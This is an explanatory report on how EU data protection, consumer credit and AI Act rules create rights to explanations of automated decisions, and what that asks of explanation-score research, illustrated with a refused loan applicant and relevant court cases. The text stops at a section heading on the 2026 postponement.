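# Explainability requirements in data and AI regulation, and what they ask of explanation research

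## What an explanation score is, and why the law made it matter

Explainability requirements are legal rules that entitle a person to an explanation when a computer system makes a decision about them or helps an official or company make one. Data protection, consumer credit and AI laws now contain such rules, but few specify what a good explanation looks like. Researchers in data management (the study of databases) and machine learning (where programs find patterns in past examples) usually explain a result by giving each input an explanation score, a number that measures how much that input contributed to the result.

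### A refused loan and a flagged household

The standard example is a loan. A client applies to a bank, which runs the client's features (items of information such as age or income) through a classifier, a program that maps them to a decision such as approve or refuse. In *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, a set of slides for a database conference, Bertossi (2022) gives the example of John, an 18-year-old plumber who earns 70K and lives in Harlem. The classifier refuses him the loan. John asks why, and Bertossi adds the question of what kind of explanation is needed.

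Databases raise the same problem even without machine learning. Suppose a city gives a tax discount to adults who live alone. One table in its database lists the adults at each address, and another lists the addresses that get the discount. Each row of a table is called a tuple. Every month the city queries the database to check whether any discounted address has two or more adults, and the result is called the query answer. This month the answer is yes, solely because of 12 Mill Lane, where the table lists a mother and her grown son, and still lists a lodger who moved out last year. The city flags the household, and the family wants to know why.

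Their first guess would probably be the lodger's row, since it is out of date. They can test this by deleting the row and running the query again. The flag stays because two adults remain. Deleting only the discount row removes the flag. The answer came from four rows, and it depends more on the discount row than on any of the other three.

### What the number measures

In *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, Bertossi (2020) treats the two cases together. In the database, a tuple's explanation score measures how much it contributed to the query answer. In the loan case, the score measures how much a feature value, such as the client's income, contributed to the decision. A higher score means a bigger contribution. Bertossi gives the example of a loan applicant whose age is five. That value could well get the highest score, which, as Bertossi explains in a 2021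 survey of the same title, would mean that the bank refused mostly because the client was so young.

Some papers, including Bertossi's *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), call the same thing an attribution score. The hard part is turning "contributed" into a number. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024), a survey by Bertossi and three co-authors, describes one way, which is to count how many other inputs must change before changing a given input makes a difference. The discount row at Mill Lane needs no other changes, so it scores higher than the lodger's row, which makes a difference only after one other resident's row is removed. Other scores average over many hypothetical cases instead.

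These scores are appealing partly because several of them, as Bertossi notes, require only a classifier's outputs. A researcher can therefore compute those scores for a black box, a program whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to read, by entering altered versions of the client's data and recording which ones change the decision.

An explanation score is given to one item of a system's input to help explain the system's output, which may itself be a score, such as a credit score. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2019), in *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*, imagine a woman who enters her data into a system that ranks people for access to a service and gets back the number 42. She can't tell from the number why she got it, how she compares with other people, or what she could do to improve. Explanation scores would be given in addition to the 42, one for each item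 she entered.

The word "contributed" also has a narrow meaning here. Azúa and Bertossi (2025) say in a footnote to *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* that they study how a query's input causes its output inside the computer, and are not trying to model causes in the real world. Similarly, a high score for income in a loan decision describes what the classifier did with the income figure. It does not show why the client earns so little or whether people on low incomes default more often.

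All of these scores are local because they concern one decision or one query answer. A global explanation describes how a system behaves in general. Bertossi's 2021 survey, for example, includes a global measure of how badly a whole database breaks its own consistency rules. John and the family at Mill Lane are asking about their own cases, so their questions call for local explanations.

### One refusal, several explanations

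A rule small enough to check by hand shows why it matters what kind of explanation we ask for. A bank's classifier looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has sufficient income, a clean payment history, and a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not. This gives eight possible applicants. The classifier approves a loan if the income is sufficient AND (the payment history is clean OR there is a guarantor), and refuses it otherwise.

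| Income sufficient | Payment history clean | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | refuse (Applicant A) |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

Applicant A fails all three tests, gets a refusal and asks why. Although the classifier is simple and nothing about it is secret, the bank could write several quite different letters explaining the refusal.

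The bank could write "your income is too low". This is true, and it is enough to explain the refusal, because the classifier refuses everyone with an insufficient income, whatever their other two values are. But if A responds by finding a better job and applying again, A will be in the fifth row of the table, and the bank will refuse again.

It could equally write "your payment history is not clean and you have no guarantor". That is also true and sufficient, because an applicant with those two values would be refused at any income. The two letters share no facts, but each fully explains the same refusal.

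A more useful letter for someone who means to reapply might read "with a sufficient income and a guarantor, you would have got the loan". This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the inputs would have led to a different decision. No single change is enough for A, so the letter has to list two. A clean payment history could replace the guarantor, so the bank has to decide whether to print one version or both. The choice could matter a good deal to A, who may be able to find a guarantor within a week but cannot undo a missed payment.

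Bertossi's plumber, similarly, would get the loan if he were 25, or if he had an income of 80K and lived in Brooklyn. Bertossi remarks that waiting seven years may not be feasible, but changing job and neighbourhood perhaps is. Both counterfactuals describe the classifier accurately, so accuracy alone is not enough to decide which one the plumber should receive.

The bank could also give a global explanation, which would state its rule rather than explain A's case. With three features that works well enough, because A can read the rule and see where the application fell short. It would work much less well for a classifier with hundreds of features and no short rule to state.

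Finally, the bank could write "your income counted most". Explanation scores support this kind of statement, and it sounds reasonable here because every approved applicant in the table has a sufficient income, while either a clean history or a guarantor meets the other requirement. Whether it is correct depends on the score. Responsibility, which is based on the smallest number of other inputs that must change along with a given input to change the decision, is the same for all three of A's values. SHAP, a widely used score for classifiers, puts income clearly ahead if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Both results are correct because the two scores measure different things, but A could not learn this from a letter that reported only the ranking.

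Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) offer one way to make sense of this variety in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that builds such methods.) They define an explanation as an answer to a question, spoken or unspoken, that helps someone understand the thing being explained. The literature has at least five definitions, and they chose this one because it is closest to how the word is used in legal settings. On this definition, A's possible letters answer different questions: what was enough for a refusal, what would have changed it, what the bank requires of everybody, and which fact weighed most. A only asked "why?", which could mean any of these. So it is hard to say which letter is best without knowing what A needs it for, and a law that grants a right to an explanation has to settle that, even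 if only by implication.

### Where the research question comes from

Explanation scores are older than the laws that made them matter. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, dates from 1953, and database researchers were applying the responsibility score to query answers by 2010. Legislation later gave a large group of people a right to an explanation and organisations a duty to produce one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the two main European texts. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the EU's Court of Justice read it in 2025, entitles people to an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in an automated decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision.

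In 2019, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich wrote an article to bring the GDPR and a New York City law on automated decisions to the attention of their own field, data management. A task force set up by the New York law was working on procedures for people to request and receive an explanation of a decision that affected them. The article's main message was that engineers cannot add legal norms to a finished system and have to treat them as a requirement from the start. It also argued that the field already had relevant tools, particularly its work on data provenance, which traces a result back to the data that produced it.

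Bertossi's 2020 survey concludes that explanations can only become more relevant as governments produce and enforce legislation on explainability, transparency and fairness in AI. It says the field still needs fundamental research on what a good explanation is, and in particular on which properties an explanation score should have. The 2021 survey repeats the point, extends the remark about legislation to data management, and adds that the question about properties "may not be beyond an answer".

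The optimism rests on the precedent of the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. The rule averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could arrive, and it is the only rule that satisfies a certain short list of conditions. Researchers later applied it to explanation, treating feature values or tuples as the players. But the conditions came from games, and a list drawn up for explanations might differ. Bertossi suggests that such a list could lead to a "still undiscovered" explanation score.

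Such a list might exist, but the surveys do not give one. Several scores might satisfy even a sensible list, or its conditions might conflict so that no score does. A list that mathematicians find natural could also leave out what matters to Applicant A, who wants to know what to do next.

Azúa and Bertossi have since worked out a list of properties that characterises another database score, the causal-effect score, and other researchers have done the same for responsibility in machine learning. There are now several such lists, each with its own score, and the difficulty is choosing among them. The choice matters because different scores can put the same tuples in opposite orders, as Azúa and Bertossi (2025) show in *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management*. They conclude that the properties alone will not settle which score to use in a given application. That requires agreement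 on what a good score-based explanation of a query answer is, which they say the field does not yet have.

Sovrano and colleagues describe a similar gap from the legal side. Technical researchers often treat an explanation as an account of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a means to accountability, human control and respect for people's rights. They add that companies, especially small ones, struggle to tell which methods would help them comply. We can't say whether a bank that sends Applicant A a list of numbers has done its duty until we know what the laws require and, separately, whether a score can provide it.

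## What European data protection and credit law requires

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, has no article headed "right to an explanation". The duty to explain comes from Article 22, which specifies which decisions are covered, and Articles 13 to 15, which set out what the controller (the body that decides how to use someone's personal data) must tell people about them. The preamble explicitly mentions explanation, which started a long academic argument. The EU's Court of Justice settled most of that argument in 2025, in a case about a ten-euro phone contract.

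### Which decisions count

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In lending, the condition about effects is easy to meet. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the decision to refuse Applicant A would qualify if no human took part in it.

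It is less clear whether the flag on 12 Mill Lane is a solely automated decision, because that depends on what follows it. If the city's query automatically cancels the family's discount, they have lost money to such a decision. If the query only leads an official to write and ask who lives there, it has not yet produced a decision that matters to them.

The word "solely" causes most of the trouble. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities said that a company cannot get round the article by having an employee routinely approve whatever the computer produces. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has to look at all the relevant data. But a genuine review does take the decision outside Article 22, and the clearest duty to explain the logic goes with it. A bank whose loan officers really reconsider each refusal may therefore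 owe applicants less information about its classifier than a bank with no loan officers, although both run the same classifier and usually reach the same results. (Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition.)

The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, although its wording reads like a right that someone has to invoke. A controller may use a solely automated decision only if it needs one to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the decision. A bank that refuses loans automatically would probably rely on the contract exception, so Applicant A would have these safeguards.

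### What the controller must tell people

Articles 13, 14 and 15 use almost the same words to require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. The controller must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance of the processing and its envisaged consequences for the person. This duty to explain applies "at least in those cases", which leaves some room to argue that controllers owe the information for other decisions too.

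The three articles differ mainly in timing. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, for example on a loan application form. Article 14 applies when the controller gets the data from somewhere else, such as a credit agency, and usually allows up to a month to inform the person. Under Article 15, the right of access, anyone can ask an organisation what data it holds on them and what it does with that data, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible, in plain language and, in most cases, free.

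When A fills in the form, there is no decision to explain yet, so the bank can only describe how its classifier works in general. After the refusal, A can make an Article 15 request. The wording of Article 15 fits both a global explanation, which would repeat the general description, and a local one, which would explain why the bank refused A in particular.

Recital 71 of the GDPR lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No article states this right as directly. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so a lawyer arguing that the GDPR gives a right to a local explanation had to derive it from the articles' phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved".

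### The argument over a right to explanation

In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi gave the best-known reply in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system functions, which a company can give before it decides anything, from an explanation of the reasons for a particular decision, which has to come afterwards. They argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first, which they preferred to call a "right to be informed".

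Their paper gives a separate reason for rejecting each possible legal basis. The safeguards in Article 22 do not mention explanation, and the recital that does is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the phrase in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital, which suggests that they omitted it from the articles deliberately. Articles 13 and 14 apply before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 can apply afterwards, but it uses the same wording as the other two, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. The paper recommends that legislators add the missing right.

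Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that "meaningful" information must be meaningful to the person asking for it, who usually has no technical training. It must let that person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining a decision. Many classifiers always give the same output for the same input. If A knows the bank's rule and A's own three values, A can work out exactly why the bank refused, so a full enough account of the system also explains the decision.

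The main question was whether the same words in Articles 13 and 15 could require different things. Wachter and her co-authors read the text more naturally, since drafters who repeat a phrase normally mean the same thing by it. But Selbst and Powles better explained the phrase's purpose, because a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who can't find out the reasons for it. European judges give a good deal of weight to purpose, and that decided the question.

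### SCHUFA and the credit agency's score

The Court had to decide who owes an explanation before it considered what the explanation must contain. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A bank refused a woman a loan after seeing her score, and she asked SCHUFA about it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual items behind the score and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision about her.

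On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's reading, the duty to give the loan applicant an explanation would have fallen only on the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The ruling places that duty on the credit agency, which has the information. National courts decide how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count, and if a lender weighs the score against many other factors, the agency could again fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

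### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading judgment on what a controller must explain is C-203/22 of 27 February 2025. According to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that she was refused even though her credit score was good.

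She complained, and an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly justifying why it withheld that information. When she tried to enforce the decision, the Vienna court handling enforcement did not know what to order the company to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

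The Court based its answer on the purpose of the right, which is to let a person put their side and contest an automated decision effectively. They can do that only if they understand the reasons for the decision, so Article 15 entitles them to those reasons. The Court called this "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for that person. Selbst and Powles were therefore right on the main point. Wachter and her co-authors remain correct that the recital is not binding and that a notice under Article 13 can only describe a system in advance, but someone who makes an Article 15 request after a decision no longer needs the recital.

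The person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog. The press release says the explanation must enable the person to understand which of their data the controller used and how.

Under the judgment, a controller does not meet this test by simply handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is "sufficiently concise and intelligible". The controller must explain the method even if it is hard to explain.

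The Vienna court, advised by an expert, had instead considered requiring disclosure of the customer's data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Some people could use that information to recalculate the score and find a mistake in it, but most customers could not. The Court of Justice chose a standard that suits most customers better. Under that standard, however, an explanation can be easy to understand and still leave its reader unable to check whether it is true.

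The Court's one concrete suggestion about form, according to the press release, was that it could be appropriate to tell the person "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt recommended with another colleague after their 2017 article. It is one acceptable way to meet the duty, and controllers may use others.

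Applicant A's case shows that the suggestion needs some care. No single change would get A the loan, so a bank that varied A's data one item at a time could report only that, which would be accurate but almost useless. To report anything helpful, the bank has to vary two items together. That is easy with three features and seven other possible applicants. With hundreds of features, nobody can try every combination, so the bank has to choose which variations to report, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing them.

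The same example suggests a limit to what the Court said about algorithms. The bank's rule is short enough for A to follow, so sending it might well be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court objected to material that people can't understand, and classifiers differ in whether people can understand them.

Explanation scores fit the judgment less well than counterfactuals do. From a letter that ranks A's income first, A learns which item mattered most, which is part of how the bank used the data, but not what income would have been enough. The words "actually applied" also create a problem for any method that explains a complicated classifier by describing a simpler imitation of it, because if the imitation differs from the original in A's case, the bank will have explained a procedure it did not use.

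#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had an interest in keeping its method secret from competitors. The Court held that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or protected data about other people, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a provision like Austria's, which as a general rule ruled out access where it would endanger a trade secret.

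So a bank cannot end the matter by telling Applicant A that the information is confidential. It can still delay scrutiny considerably, because A would have to complain or go to court before anyone independent examined the classifier. Few people will do that over a small loan or a ten-euro phone contract.

### The Uber cases

Uber has the same problem as credit agencies. It uses software to allocate work to drivers and to detect fraud, and drivers lose their Uber income if it blocks their accounts. Its European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority have handled the main disputes.

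Drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal sued after Uber deactivated their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a district court largely accepted this. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about most of the deactivations it considered. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part, so these deactivations counted as automated decisions. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the logic behind the decisions, and held that Uber's interest in its trade secrets did not justify not telling drivers why they had lost their work.

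A second dispute began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case passed to the Dutch authority under the GDPR's rules for cross-border cases. The Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, in a decision that Sterling dates to 17 August 2026 in the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Sterling ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR so far, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

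In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, posted an official summary titled *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low, and permanently removed them if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The CNIL explains that the decisions counted as automated because no human intervened in them.

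Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, which no court has yet confirmed. A spokesperson told Sterling that the company strongly disagreed with the decision and that its policies included human reviews.

The authority's findings rest on Article 22 and on Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data. The fine shows that automating such decisions without a proper legal basis and without telling people can be very expensive. Despite its size, it adds little on what Uber should have written to a particular driver who asked why the software had blocked the account. That is an Article 15 question, which the Court of Justice addressed in 2025. The Dutch authority has been working on guidance that may help. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, mentions a 2025 draft on human intervention and an April 2026 draft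 on the right to an explanation.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Someone in A's position can now use a more specific rule in the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages. It works through national laws, so the exact wording of A's right depends on where A lives.

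Article 18 of the directive covers creditworthiness assessments, in which the lender judges whether the applicant is likely to repay. If an assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them so and inform them of their right to a human assessment.

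The directive's explanation requirement applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, as nearly every modern one does. It omits the GDPR's word "solely", and this may be the directive's most useful feature. Under the GDPR, a bank could argue that its loan officer made the real decision, so it didn't have to explain the classifier to A.

The directive also places the duty on the lender, even when the score came from an agency. That suits the consumer, who has dealt only with the lender, but the lender may not know how the score works. In the SCHUFA case, the Court dealt with this problem by making the agency answerable as well. Lenders will probably now need contracts that require their agencies to provide usable explanations. A refused applicant could also ask the lender for an explanation under the directive and the agency for one under the GDPR, and the two might not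 match.

The rule is too new for courts to have settled what makes an explanation "clear and comprehensible". Since its language resembles Article 15 of the GDPR, courts may well borrow from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. A bank that sends A only a list of explanation scores would risk breaching either law.

### Changes to the GDPR under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Three of its changes to the GDPR are relevant to explanations.

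| Provision | In force now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12(5), refusing requests | A controller may refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | It could also refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, and would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive |
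| Article 13, notices when collecting data | The controller must inform people unless they already have the information | A controller whose activity is not data-intensive could often skip the notice if it had reasonable grounds to assume that people knew the basics, but not if it made Article 22 decisions |
| Article 22, automated decisions | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | The article would say that such decisions are allowed in the same three situations, and a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it |

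The change to Article 22 attracted the most attention, but it would not have removed the duty to explain. People would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and Articles 13 to 15 would still have referred to Article 22. The change would probably have increased the number of decisions to explain, because companies could have automated more of them without worrying that a human, such as a bank's loan officer, could have done the same job.

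The change to Article 12 is arguably the more serious one for people seeking an explanation, because getting an explanation of an individual decision depends on an Article 15 request. People often make these requests for reasons other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) gives the example of Uber drivers who used them to defend their rights as workers. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. If a driver asks why the software blocked an account in order to prepare an employment claim, the company could reply that the request had nothing to do with protecting data. It is uncertain whether that reply would succeed, but the driver would have to argue about the motive for the request before getting an explanation.

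#### The Council's position

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, moved away from much of this early on. By March 2026 its first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed those changes and welcomed their apparent removal.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note that the presidency sent to the other governments in June, gives the clearest reasoning. It argues that a simplification exercise is the wrong place to rewrite the GDPR's "core principles and concepts". Its long list of GDPR changes contains none to Article 22, but the note keeps an exemption from the duty to inform people where there are reasonable grounds to assume that they already have the information and the processing is unlikely to create a high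 risk.

Article 12(5) was harder to settle. Some governments wanted to let controllers refuse a request if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was excessive or made with abusive intent. The presidency objected that this would affect people's ability to use their rights, did not match the Court's latest case law and could lead to more disputes over refusals. It still put the wording in brackets and asked governments which version they preferred. One bracketed phrase would require the suspicion to rest on "objective circumstances" in the request or the person's conduct, which would make it harder for a company to rely on guesses about motives.

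The governments were due to adopt a position at the end of June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. They reached agreement on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and that Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and makes it easier to train AI on such data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Neither Rudl nor White mentions restoring the Article 22 changes, so the Council has most likely left that article as it is. They do not report the outcome on Article 12(5) either, and the June note is weak evidence of it because the presidency had left the wording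 open.

#### Parliament

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says it largely keeps the safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart.

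Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Parliament needs that position before it can start negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission. Until the three agree on a text, Articles 12, 13 and 22 apply in their present form.

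## What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates products. Most of its duties fall on the companies that make or use the systems, and only Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, justifies such rules on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or a public benefit.

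The duties on explanation apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the main uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so a bank that builds and uses its own classifier is both provider and deployer.

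The Act covers only AI systems, which by definition infer from their input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes programs that follow rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore applies to Applicant A's refusal if a program learned the three-feature rule from past loans, but probably not if the bank's staff wrote the same rule by hand, even though A would be refused either way. The rest of this section assumes that the bank's classifier learned its rule. The city's monthly database query is handwritten, so the family at 12 Mill Lane almost certainly has no right to an explanation under the Act, even if they lose their discount because of the flag.

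### Who owes what to whom

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Applies to Annex III systems from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, and instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | The means to understand and override it | 2 December 2027 |
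| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that it is using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the decision | Uncertain, possibly 2 August 2026 |

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, this has to cover the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise and how relevant its different parameters are. It also has to assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. This is a global explanation for specialists, and Applicant A has no right to see it. Smaller companies may supply the same elements in a simplified form, under a 2026 amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). (The institute is a non-profit organisation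 that works on AI risks and publishes an annotated copy of the Act.)

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A provider could therefore argue that its system has no such capability to describe, but it would still have to make the output interpretable.

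Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer, such as a loan officer, must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools and methods available, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily.

Explanation scores fit these two articles better than the right of a refused applicant. A loan officer can be trained to read them, can compare many cases, and can look up the facts behind a high score. If the software ranks A's income first, an officer who knows that A started a better-paid job last week has a reason to check whether the income figure is out of date. But the officer needs to know which score the software uses, because the responsibility score and SHAP rank A's three values differently.

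Deployers have two duties towards the people they decide about. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it does. Without this notice, many people would not know there was anything to ask about. The second duty, to give an explanation, comes under Article 86.

### Article 86 clause by clause

The full text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, is one long sentence followed by two short limits.

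The right to an explanation applies to "a decision which is taken by the deployer", so a score that nobody acts on does not trigger it. The request also goes to the deployer, even if another company built the system. This could cause trouble when a credit agency runs the scoring system and sends a bank only a number, because the bank makes the decision but arguably only the agency uses the AI system. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in the SCHUFA case and might do the same here, but the AI Act has its own definitions.

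Article 86 applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" from a high-risk AI system. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers a classifier's output and then refuses the loan, the decision can still fall under Article 86. This difference matters because Article 14 of the AI Act encourages the kind of human review that removes a decision from the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR.

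It is less clear how much the officer must rely on the output for the article to apply. Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article omits that word. A bank could cite the recital to argue that the classifier was only one factor among several. However, the article is the binding text, and its wording is broader.

Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III." The list includes systems for hiring and managing workers, deciding access to education, assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and scoring credit. Article 86 excludes the systems listed under point 2, which are safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The credit scoring entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If a bank refused an applicant credit because a fraud detector flagged the application,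 the applicant would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though a refusal based on a credit score would have the same result.

Article 86 applies to a decision that produces "legal effects or similarly significantly affects" a person. The GDPR uses almost the same phrase, and refusing a loan should meet it. Article 86 adds that the person must consider the effect adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this depends on the person's own view, a refused applicant would not have to prove that the refusal violated a right before asking why it happened. Fundamental rights include data protection and non-discrimination, so most refused applicants could plausibly cite one.

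The bank has to explain **"the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure"**, which means saying what its software did. The software might have refused A automatically, recommended a refusal that an officer accepted, or supplied one figure among many. A letter that explained only how the classifier weighed A's income would omit that role.

The phrase **"the main elements of the decision taken"** is the hardest to interpret. On a narrow reading, the bank could write only that A's score was below its threshold and that an officer found no reason to make an exception. A would not learn why the score was low. On a broader reading, the main elements include the facts that produced the score, so the bank would have to mention A's income and probably the payment history and missing guarantor.

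The broader reading seems better. Recital 171 describes an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights, and A would struggle to challenge a refusal knowing only that a number was too low. But "main elements" suggests a short account, and the article does not require a counterfactual. A bank could tell A which facts counted against the application without saying that a sufficient income and a guarantor would have been enough.

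Article 86(2) removes the right to an explanation where EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception or restriction. For example, a country could use this to protect a police investigation. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide it elsewhere.

Because of the fallback rule, Article 86 adds little for A. If the refusal was solely automated, A can use the GDPR right that the Court confirmed in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If an officer took part, the Consumer Credit Directive entitles A to an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. Article 86 might still help if, for instance, the bank explained the assessment but not what the officer did with it. Article 86 matters more for a mortgage, which the directive does not cover, or for a job application that a recruiter rejected after reading a computer's ranking. Its importance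 for Uber drivers is somewhere in between, because the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, has its own right to an explanation of automated and computer-assisted decisions.

Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the answer. If the bank ignores A's request, A can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, which for a bank is normally the financial regulator. Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, so national law decides the penalty in most cases.

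### The 2026 postponement

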